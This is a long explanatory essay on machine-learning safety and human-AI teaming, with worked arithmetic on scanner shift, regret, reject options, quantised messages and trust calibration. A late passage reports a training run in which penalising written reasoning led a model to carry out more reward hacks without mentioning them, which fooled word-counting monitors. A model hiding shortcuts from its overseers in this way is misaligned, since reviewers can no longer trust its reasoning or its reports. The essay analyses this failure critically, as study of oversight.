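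Varshney observes that these problems tend to occur together. In what he calls Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, errors are serious, representative data are scarce, and each model may make few predictions. A web portal choosing its top story, a Type B application, has billions of clicks to learn from and can do little damage. Varshney thought minimising average loss was enough for Type B applications. This division does not fit a general-purpose chatbot well, because the same model may suggest a film to one person and interpret a symptom for the next.

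### Mismatch in both directions

In the scanner example from the previous section, readings centre on 0 for healthy patients and on 2 for patients with tumours, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports a tumour above a threshold of 1. If a new scanner adds $\delta$ to every reading and the threshold stays put, the error rate becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(\delta - 1) + \Phi(-\delta - 1)\right]$$

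where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first term is the rate of false alarms and the second the rate of missed tumours. Swapping $\delta$ for $-\delta$ only exchanges the two terms, so a scanner that subtracts 1 raises the error rate to the same 26.1% as one that adds 1. The patients would notice a difference. The table assumes that half of them have tumours, and that a missed tumour costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

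| Shift in readings | False alarms | Missed tumours | Error rate | Average cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 26.1% | 5.01 |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.67 |
| +1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0.48 |

The upward shift makes the model less accurate but reduces the cost of its errors, because the threshold of 1 wrongly treats the two errors as equally bad. With the human costs included, the best threshold for the old scanner is about −0.5, which lowers the average cost to 0.41. In this example, that threshold also gives some protection against an unforeseen scanner, since the cost under a downward shift is 0.82 instead of 5.01.

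If the hospital knew that its new scanner subtracted 1, it could move the threshold and would face ordinary risk again. The epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the size or direction of the shift. With prejudiced records, like the hiring decisions in the previous section, the test data usually have the same bias as the training data. Dutta et al. (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, used the mismatch theory to show that the same classifier can appear to lose accuracy for the sake of fairness when evaluated on a biased dataset, but lose none when evaluated on an ideal, unbiased distribution.

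### Removing the hazard

Möller and Hansson grouped the ways engineers make things safe into four strategies, and Varshney looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning. *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard. For example, filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen removes the danger of the gas catching fire, whereas keeping the hydrogen and guarding against sparks only controls that danger.

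The hazard in a learned model is a pattern that holds only in the training data. Developers can remove such patterns if they can read the model, or if they give it only features that cause the outcome. IBM's team noticed the clause about the acquired company because the resignation model was a set of rules. In the 2022 lecture, Varshney shows a rule for granting home-equity credit that won a competition for explainable models. A loan officer could check the whole rule in a minute, because it has just two alternative sets of conditions, each with thresholds for the number of satisfactory accounts, an outside risk score, and the share of revolving credit in use.

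Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude explanations added afterwards to a model too complex to read, because such an explanation is not the rule that the model follows. Readable models may score worse on data like the training set, but they accept this in exchange for less uncertainty. Readability also helps in calculating worst cases. The lecture describes a method that finds how far a model can deviate, over a chosen set of inputs, from a reference model regarded as safe. For decision trees and rule lists, a computer can find the largest deviation exactly and efficiently.

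The strategy works best when people can understand each feature. A reader who sees "contract forbids leaving" will know what is wrong, but nobody can check a list of pixel values this way. In 2017, Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design.

### Reserves for the worst case

Engineers also build structures to bear more than the load they expect. A *safety factor* is the ratio of the greatest load a structure can bear to the load it was designed for, and a *safety margin* is the difference between the two. The simplest equivalent in machine learning is to leave room for a model's stated uncertainty. For example, if a program counts a crowd from images, the venue can stop admitting people while the count is still far enough below capacity to allow for the program's uncertainty.

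The more general version uses a symbol, $\theta$, for whatever is unknown, such as which scanner the patients will pass through. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the risk of model $h$ under condition $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ the lowest risk that anyone could have achieved by knowing $\theta$ in advance. The developer then picks the model that minimises one of these:

$$\max_\theta\,\left[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta\,\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

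The difference in the first expression is the *regret*, or how much worse the model does than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two models, which have the following error rates on scanners like those in the training data and on new ones.

| | Familiar scanners | New scanners | Average if 95% of scans are familiar | Worst-case regret | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
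| Model A | 10% | 30% | 11.0% | 12 points | 1.67 |
| Model B | 12% | 18% | 12.3% | 2 points | 1.20 |

Model A makes fewer errors on average. But if the scans come from new machines, a hospital using Model A makes 12 more errors per hundred patients than it needed to, while with Model B the excess is at most 2. Regret is a better guide here than the worst error rate alone. If both models were wrong on 40% of some blurred scans, their worst error rates would be identical and would not help the hospital choose between them. Their regrets would not change, because neither choice of model would have reduced the errors on those scans.

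The cautious choice, Model B, makes 200 extra errors for every 10,000 patients if no new scanner ever arrives. Choosing a model only by its worst case means accepting such errors however unlikely that case is, and it protects only against the conditions that someone thought to list.

The fairness requirement from the previous section is a safety factor too. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's version, the risk of harm to a protected group should be no more than 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Written as risk per person, with $\mathcal{X}_p$ for the protected group and $\mathcal{X}_u$ for the others, the requirement is

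$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L(X,h(X),Y) \mid X \in \mathcal{X}_p]}{\mathbb{E}[L(X,h(X),Y) \mid X \in \mathcal{X}_u]} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

The formula printed in the 2016 paper compares the total harm in each group without dividing by the number of people, so small groups pass too easily. A group that makes up a tenth of the population could face more than eleven times everyone else's risk per person and still satisfy it. In the Carnegie Council talk, Varshney speaks of conditional risks, which is the version above. The paper also reverses the bound, requiring the ratio to be at least 4/5. That number comes from a legal rule of thumb about benefits, such as the share of applicants hired, where a low ratio is a sign of unfairness, but for harms the sign is a high ratio.

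Surnames in rural India indicate religion and caste. In a project on loans for solar panels there, including surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. Deleting them would not have been enough, because other features may carry the same information, so Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest constraining the model's results for each group instead.

### The Bayesian objection

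Some decision theorists see no need to treat uncertainty separately from risk, because a Bayesian represents any ignorance as a probability. On this view, if the hospital does not know how many scans will come from new machines, it should assign a probability to each possibility, use those probabilities to average each model's error, and buy the model with the lower average. Varshney mentions this objection in the talk and the papers but does not answer it.

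Whichever model the hospital chooses, it acts as though it had assigned a probability to a scan coming from a new machine. If $p$ is the share of scans from new machines, Model A errs on $10 + 20p$ percent of patients and Model B on $12 + 6p$ percent. The rates are equal at $p = 1/7$, or about 14%. A hospital that chooses Model B acts as though it expects more than 14%, even if its stated reason is to limit regret. If it actually expects 5%, the Bayesian will ask why it is accepting more errors than necessary.

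One answer is that the 5% may not be based on any evidence. A hospital that has counted its scans for ten years and a hospital whose manager made up a number could both write down 5%, and the average would be the same for both. A Bayesian can correctly reply that the first hospital would keep its figure when surprising scans arrived, while the second would soon revise it. So Bayesian methods can record the difference between chance and ignorance, but the Bayesian denies that ignorance calls for a different rule for making choices.

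The Bayesian approach is probably better for a single decision-maker with carefully considered beliefs, but safety decisions rarely have one. The vendor who estimates $p$ wants to sell the model, the hospital has its own estimate, and the patients, who would suffer the harm, have not agreed to either. Worst-case regret gives them a figure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of $p$, though it does depend on which conditions someone chose to include. The break-even point is useful under either approach. A hospital that knows the better choice changes when $p$ reaches 14% can ask whether it is confident that $p$ will stay below that, which is much easier than estimating $p$ exactly.

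Neither approach covers a condition that nobody imagined, because it has no probability in a Bayesian analysis and is not among the cases compared under a worst-case rule. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that anticipating how novelty will arise is difficult, and that this is a key challenge for systems operating in open worlds. That difficulty is a good reason to use the remaining two strategies, which do not require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

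### Failing safely

A model with a *reject option* withholds its answer when its confidence is low, and a person takes the case. This is similar to a train's dead man's switch, which stops the train if the driver lets go for any reason. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the aim as systems that "know what they don't know."

Most classifiers are least confident near the *decision boundary*, the line between one answer and the other. For the scan reader, this is the threshold of 1, where a tumour is as likely as not. Suppose the model passes every reading between 0.5 and 1.5 to a radiologist. On the old scanner, the radiologist receives 24% of the scans, and the model's error rate falls from 15.9% on all scans to 8.8% on those it still classifies.

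This trade-off works well while the training data are representative. When the new scanner adds 1 to every reading, the model's error rate on the scans it keeps rises to 20.2%, but the share it refers falls slightly, to 22%. A hospital that monitored the number of referrals for signs of trouble would therefore see nothing wrong.

Regions with no training data pose a worse problem. If a metal implant produces a reading of 6, far from anything in the training data, the model uses the two bell curves to calculate a 99.995% chance of a tumour, because the reading is a long way from the boundary. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that distance from the boundary signals confidence only where training cases are plentiful, because the boundary there marks a real overlap between the classes. Elsewhere the boundary comes from inductive bias, so distance from it means very little. They advise sending any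 case with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is. This requires a second check, separate from the model's confidence, that measures how unusual a case is.

A person also needs time to take over. A radiologist can look at a scan the next day, but a self-driving car may have only milliseconds, in which case the only safe way to fail is to stop in some reasonable way. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a car on autopilot that did not brake for a tall white truck against a bright sky, in the first known fatal crash in over 130 million miles. A reject option would not have helped unless the car had detected something unusual.

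### Safeguards outside the model

*Procedural safeguards* are the audits, training and posted warnings that surround a product. Many people who set up machine-learning systems are not specialists and can do harm by choosing the wrong training data or testing the model poorly. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose software that guides them and warns them about such mistakes. They also recommend publishing code and, more importantly, data, so that outsiders can look for hazards. The code alone is of little use for this when a system gets its behaviour from examples.

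Records of past accidents also help when a system, such as a surgical robot, has too many possible outcomes to list them all and judge how harmful each would be. Alemzadeh and colleagues went through 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to find out what had gone wrong in robotic surgery, how badly, and what the surgical teams did next. Patients had suffered minor injuries and interrupted operations even though the robots had safe-fail mechanisms. Often several causes combined, such as a faulty instrument, a surgeon's action and the patient's medical history.

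Such accidents suggest that nobody can find every hazard by examining a model. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and building a system around it that is safe even when the model fails. A hospital could require a second reading of every scan from a newly installed machine until the model has a track record on that machine. That rule would catch the shifted scanner, which neither the model's accuracy nor its reject option would reveal.

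### How consistent current models are, and how often they guess

Safety depends partly on whether a model gives the right answer every time and whether it declines to answer when it does not know. Two sets of measurements from late 2026 tested these behaviors in large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model attempted every task six times. If it succeeded $c$ times, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. Occasional failures lower this score sharply. Five successes out of six is 83% by the usual measure but only 33% by this one. The strictest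 score multiplies these chances across the four tasks in a family, giving the probability of 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

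Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try and by 29 points on all sixteen. On average, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt, and half from tasks that it sometimes got right. The intermittent failures are more troubling for anyone who tests a system before use, because a single trial may well miss them. Failing one task also only weakly predicted failing its close variants. In most task families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it had trouble with only one of the four tasks.

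However, different models tended to fail on the same task. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This weakens the case for using a second model as a safety reserve. Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 3 on vision. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

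Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that some earlier model had failed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Individual people got 90.8% of the original tasks right, but nobody asked them to answer repeatedly, so the figures don't show that people are more consistent. The test measures reliability rather than safety, because miscounting mugs harms no one.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing by asking models factual questions in fields including health and law. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. The rate is therefore the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5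 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates, 8%, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

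The net score also includes a judgement about harm. A wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, and declining scores zero, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer did $k$ times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeded $k/(k+1)$. For advice about a drug dose, $k$ might be 9 or more, so the model should refer a question to a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. Kelly and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for counting mugs but would train a medical system to answer when it should defer to a person.

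A different model did better on each test. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent on easy tasks but guessed on most of the facts it did not know. Gemini 4 Argon was well behind on consistency but hardly ever guessed. A hospital with a doctor ready to take every question the model declines to answer might reasonably prefer Argon, while Astra's consistency would matter more in routine work that nobody checks.

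## Teaming as communication between a machine and a person

When a radiologist makes the final decision about a scan, the patient depends on how accurate the radiologist and the model are together. *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues, 2018) argues that this combined accuracy is what counts, and sets out to prove that it improves when the model communicates more than its conclusion. The paper is responding to some people's view that only the model's own accuracy matters, so making a model easier to understand is not worth any loss of accuracy.

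Their mathematics comes from distributed detection, a branch of signal processing about sensors that observe the same event but cannot share everything they observe. Computers can communicate billions of bits a second and people only hundreds, so a model has to compress what it has found for a person. In the 2022 lecture, Varshney calls this a "last mile problem", which usually means the final stretch of a delivery, from the depot to the customer's door.

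### A machine that reports to a person

Each patient has a label $Y$, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. The machine observes features $X_1$, such as the scan. The person observes something else, $X_2$, such as the patient's history or an intuition that would be hard to record as data. The machine first calculates a *likelihood ratio*,

$$\Lambda(x_1) = \frac{f(x_1 \mid y=1)}{f(x_1 \mid y=0)}$$

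which is how many times more probable the scan would be if the patient had the disease than if not. A ratio of 6 is fairly strong evidence of disease, 1/6 is equally strong evidence against it, and 1 is no evidence either way.

The person never sees this ratio. A *quantiser* divides the range of possible ratios into $k$ intervals, with boundaries $b_1, \dots, b_{k-1}$, and sends only the number of the interval:

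$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Lambda(x_1) < b_1 \\ 2 & \text{if } b_1 \le \Lambda(x_1) < b_2 \\ \;\vdots & \\ k & \text{if } b_{k-1} \le \Lambda(x_1) \end{cases}$$

A forecaster does much the same thing when describing 14.3 degrees as "mild", replacing an exact number with a broad category. Varshney and colleagues represent a black box as the case $k=2$, where the message can take only two values, yes or no. They represent an interpretable model with any larger $k$.

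The person then combines the message with their own observation. If the two are independent among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it, the person can multiply their likelihood ratios:

$$\Lambda(u, x_2) = \frac{P(u \mid y=1)}{P(u \mid y=0)} \times \frac{f(x_2 \mid y=1)}{f(x_2 \mid y=0)}$$

If half the patients have the disease and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision is to diagnose the disease whenever this product is greater than 1.

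### Three messages against two

Suppose half the patients have the disease, and the machine sends one of three messages. The person looks for a sign that is right 70% of the time. A positive sign multiplies the odds of disease by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a negative sign divides them by 7/3.

| Message | Probability if disease is present | Probability if disease is absent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of disease with a positive sign | Chance of disease with a negative sign |
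|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 28% | 7% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 93% | 72% |

The person alone errs on 30% of patients, and the machine alone errs on 25%. The machine is confidently wrong about 10% of patients and has to guess for the 30% in the middle, which adds errors on another 15% of patients.

Together, the machine and the person err on only 19% of patients. Whatever the person sees, the disease is more likely than not after "high" and less likely than not after "low", so the person's sign changes the decision only when the message is "middle". The best rule is therefore to follow the machine when it is confident and the person's sign when it is not. The machine's confident errors still affect 10% of patients, and the person gets 30% of the middle cases wrong, which adds another 9% of patients.

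Suppose the vendor simplifies the display by merging "middle" and "high" into a single alarm. The machine alone misses 10% of the sick patients and raises a false alarm for 40% of the healthy ones, so it still errs on 25% overall, and anyone who tested only the machine would see no change in its error rate. But the team's error rate rises to 24.5%, barely better than the machine's. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, slightly weaker than the person's own sign. When the alarm sounds but the sign is absent, the chance of disease is 49%, so the person should narrowly reject the alarm. The team then diagnoses the disease only when both the alarm and the sign are present, and it misses 37% of the sick patients, compared with 19% before.

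The example also shows why a less accurate model can sometimes be worth having. A readable model might send the same three messages but be confidently wrong about 15% of patients instead of 10%. Alone, it would err on 30% of patients, five percentage points more than the black box. With the person, it would err on 24%, slightly less than the black box does with the same person.

The person's skill matters too. Someone whose own sign was right more than six times in seven should ignore the machine, because even "high" or "low" would be weaker evidence than that sign.

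When only a yes or no can pass between the two, the error rate can also fall to 19% if the person reports the sign to the machine and the machine decides, because the machine has three levels of evidence and the person only two. Varshney and colleagues cite earlier work on pairs of sensors that found the less noisy one should often, but not always, decide. They also quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said that people and machines can be combined "provided the machine has the last word". Hospitals have reasons outside this mathematics for giving a doctor the last word, including responsibility for the patient. If they do, the quality of the machine's message matters more.

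### The theorem and a correction

To generalise from such examples, Varshney and colleagues use *Chernoff information*, which measures how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart. Let $p_j$ be the probability of message $j$ when the disease is present, and $q_j$ its probability when the disease is absent. The Chernoff information is

$$C = -\log \min_{0<\lambda<1} \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{\,1-\lambda} q_j^{\,\lambda}$$

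If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 for every $\lambda$ and $C$ is zero. The less they overlap, the smaller the sum can be and the larger $C$ becomes. By Chernoff's theorem, if someone could collect $n$ independent observations of the same patient, the error rate of the best decision rule would fall roughly as $e^{-nC}$.

Varshney and colleagues' first theorem states that the person's total evidence, meaning the message together with their own observation, contains more Chernoff information when the message has more levels. The main step is an inequality about merging two levels:

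$$p_1^{1-\lambda} q_1^{\lambda} + p_2^{1-\lambda} q_2^{\lambda} \;\le\; (p_1+p_2)^{1-\lambda}(q_1+q_2)^{\lambda}$$

The two sides are equal only if both levels have the same likelihood ratio, in which case the person learned nothing from the distinction between them. For "middle" and "high" with $\lambda = 1/2$, the left side is 0.545 and the right side is 0.6. Merging them therefore increases the sum and reduces the Chernoff information.

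The proof has a small mistake. To include the person, equation 4 of the paper adds the Chernoff information of the message to that of the person's observation. This is exact only if the same $\lambda$ minimises both sums. Otherwise the total is too large, because the joint calculation has to use one $\lambda$ for both. With three messages the example is symmetrical, so $\lambda = 1/2$ minimises both sums, and adding 0.236 and 0.087 correctly gives 0.323 (using natural logarithms). After the merger, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.54 for the message but still 0.5 for the person, so addition gives 0.2568 instead of the true value, 0.2564.

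The theorem still holds because the merging inequality holds at every $\lambda$, and the person's own observation contributes the same factor whether the message is fine or coarse. So at the best $\lambda$ for the coarse message, the finer message has the smaller sum, and using the finer message's own best $\lambda$ can only reduce that sum further. In the example, a team with the merged alarm would need about 26% more observations of each patient to reduce its error rate as much as a team with the unmerged alarm.

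The final step is less secure, because Varshney and colleagues conclude that the probability of error itself is always higher with two levels than with more. Chernoff's theorem describes how quickly errors decline over many observations, but a radiologist usually gets one message about one scan. For a single decision, we can safely conclude only that an ideal user will do no worse with the finer message, since they could ignore the extra distinction, and they may do no better. For example, if a machine divides its alarms into weak ones, with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, and strong ones, with a ratio of 3.5, both outweigh the person's 7/3. The person should then follow every alarm, whichever kind it is, so the extra distinction makes no difference.

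The comparison also requires the machine to set sensible boundaries between levels. Three levels that put nearly every patient in the middle would be less useful than two well-chosen ones. Varshney and colleagues do not claim that more levels always make a model more interpretable, since people can only take in so much. They exclude messages with a very large number of levels.

### Evidence that overlaps

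The assumption of independence is doubtful in a reading room, because the radiologist and the machine look at the same image. Suppose the scans that the machine labels "middle" are blurred, and the person can only guess at them too, but is right on 79% of the others. The person is still right on 70% of scans overall, and the machine's messages have the same probabilities as before. Yet the team now errs on 25% of patients, no better than the machine alone, and merging "middle" with "high" makes no difference. If instead the person were right on 90% of the middle scans and 61% of the others, the team would err on only 13%. The gain from teamwork therefore depends on which scans the person reads accurately, and average accuracy does not show this.

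The National Academies quote a related finding that when a person's performance is highly correlated with a machine's, it does not matter whether the person's trust matches the machine's abilities. In the blurred-scan example, the person could know exactly when the machine was unsure and still be unable to improve on its answer.

Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of evidence may be strongly dependent, but conjecture that their main conclusion would still hold. It holds in the weak sense that extra detail cannot hurt an ideal user, but the blurred scans show that the detail may be worthless.

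They name two other limits. They assume that the machine's designers know the true probability distributions, which makes every kind of model equally accurate. With limited training data, a readable model may be less accurate than a black box, so a hospital cannot use the theorem to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability. They also count a black box that displays its score as "low", "middle" or "high" as interpretable, although nobody could inspect how it arrived at the score. They have shown the value of communicating degrees of confidence, which is only part of what people usually mean by interpretability.

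### Relying too much and too little

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the person knows exactly how much evidence each message provides and how common the disease is, and combines the two without error. If only one patient in ten had the disease, "high" with a negative sign would mean a 22% chance of disease instead of 72%. A doctor who moved from a specialist clinic to a screening programme would have to learn to interpret the same three words differently.

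Real users fall short of this mainly through misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defined misuse as overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of automation that could have helped. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

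In the three-message example, a person who always accepts the machine's best guess errs on 25% of patients, and one who always ignores it errs on 30%. Milder distrust might cause no extra errors. Suppose the person takes the square root of the machine's likelihood ratios, which gives its evidence half the proper weight. "High" then has a likelihood ratio of 2.45 instead of 6, but this still outweighs the person's 2.33, so every decision stays the same. If the weight falls below about 47%, the person's own sign determines every decision and the error rate jumps from 19% to 30%. So Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave a model too little weight does not by itself establish how many extra errors this caused.

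Lee and See define *calibration* as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. But a person's trust can be calibrated on average and still lead to avoidable errors. The machine in the example is right 75% of the time, and a person might trust it to exactly that degree. If they apply that trust equally to every message, they will always prefer the machine's guess to their own sign, which is right only 70% of the time, and the team will err on 25% of patients. However, the machine is right about 86% of the time when it says "low" or "high", and only 50% of the time when it says "middle". Lee and See use the term *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. In this example, resolution accounts for the whole drop in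 the team's error rate from 25% to 19%.

A third quality of trust is *specificity*, which is whether a person trusts particular parts of a system or all of it. A radiologist might rightly trust a scan reader to find large tumours but not small ones, or trust last month's version but not the one the vendor installed overnight.

Much of people's trust in a system has little to do with the system itself. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. That gap is too wide to reflect differences in the systems alone, so two users might give the same message very different weights before either has used the system. Wording can also affect trust. According to Lee and See, computers that use phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tend to appeal to dominant people,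 while "Perhaps you should do this" tends to appeal to submissive ones. A designer could therefore change how much people rely on a machine by rephrasing its messages, without changing the evidence behind them.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. By that description, the ideal user in the example is biased, because they diagnose the disease when the system outputs "high" despite a negative sign. But deferring is right here, because the chance of disease is still 72%. To call someone's reliance inappropriate, an observer has to know how strong both pieces of evidence were, not just that the person overruled their own impression.

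### Messages that mislead

Even an ideal user will make more errors if the machine's messages are not truthful. Suppose the machine stops sending "middle" and instead reports "low" or "high" at random for those patients. Its own error rate is still 25%, the same as when it admitted that it was unsure and then guessed. But "high" now has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 6, and the team's error rate rises from 19% to 25%. Telling the person about the change would not help. A ratio of 3 still outweighs their own sign, so they should follow the machine every time, and they can no longer tell which cases need their own judgement. When chatbots guess at facts they do not know, their users likewise cannot tell which answers need their own judgement.

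The messages from large language models are much richer than three words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

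According to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the run. But the features of solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the words would therefore have given the false impression that the problem was disappearing.

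In the two-node model, reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut became weaker evidence of an honest solution over training. If honest solutions never mention a shortcut, such reasoning was about 8.9 times as probable from an honest solution as from a hack at the start of training, but only 2.7 times as probable by the end. A reader who kept using the first ratio would have been far too confident that a solution was honest, and couldn't have discovered the error from the text.

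This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. In a similar Google run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

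The problem can also arise without a penalty of this kind. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, can make the model rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching increase in how often its reasoning discloses them. The reasoning still looks coherent, so it is risky to assume that a fluent explanation is truthful. Asking users whether they found the explanation helpful would not show whether it is truthful, so someone has to compare it with what the model did.

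### What the model leaves out

Lee and See list three kinds of information that people need to trust a system appropriately: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The words "low", "middle" and "high" convey something about performance. A rule that a loan officer can read would also convey process. But nothing in the two-node model corresponds to purpose, because Varshney and colleagues assume that the machine and the person are working to identify the same label and avoid the same errors.

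The theorem holds for any label, including a bad one. Suppose a vendor trained its scan reader to predict which patients would go on to have a profitable procedure, but told the hospital that it predicted disease. Its messages about procedures could be finely graded and perfectly accurate, and a radiologist who combined them with the patient's history would become very good at predicting procedures. Better communication would improve the team's predictions of procedures, even though the hospital wanted to predict disease.

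A bad purpose can also influence the choice of quantiser. Suppose a vendor earns a fee for each follow-up scan after an alarm. With three messages, the machine sends "high" for 35% of patients. If the vendor merges "middle" with "high", the alarm sounds for 65%. The vendor could truthfully tell the hospital that the machine was as accurate as before, because its error rate on its own would still be 25%.

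The National Academies observe that most research on teams and automation assumes a shared goal, and argue that researchers should examine this assumption. Goals can diverge even when everyone means well. A military system might act on information from a whole region while the soldiers beside it see only their own street, so the soldiers may distrust it even though it performs well. Conversely, a person can reasonably rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important. The two-node model would include only the additional errors on the first task.

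Communication in the model also runs in only one direction, once per patient. Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier driving in a convoy with self-driving trucks, who needs to know what the trucks will do if they meet an obstacle. They suggest including a way to ask "what if" questions and get answers in the driver's own language. The National Academies go further and ask for *directability*, which means that each party can influence what the other does. A radiologist who realised that a scan reader was serving the vendor's interests would need a way to correct it, or at least to stop using it. The two-node model also has no channel for value alignment, since the person cannot tell the machine what they care about.

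## How human–AI teams perform in experiments and in use

In theory, a person who weighs a machine's message correctly will do at least as well, on average, as either would alone, but in practice people often do worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

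### Teams compared with their better member

Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By this measure, across 370 comparisons, human–AI teams scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped people, but giving the whole task to the better partner would have helped more, at least on the measures that researchers recorded.

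Comparing teams with the better partner is slightly biased against teams. Researchers learn which partner is better only after the experiment, and when the two perform similarly, luck helps determine which one scores higher and inflates that score. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital.

Team performance depended largely on which partner was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the team outperformed the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On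 photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the hotel review result has a simpler explanation. Someone who is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question can add very little evidence, so even perfect judgement about when to trust the AI might not have raised the team's accuracy much above 73%.

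Some arithmetic shows what a team needs in order to beat its machine. Suppose the AI is right on a share $a$ of cases, and the person corrects a share $c$ of its errors but spoils a share $s$ of its right answers. The team's accuracy is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

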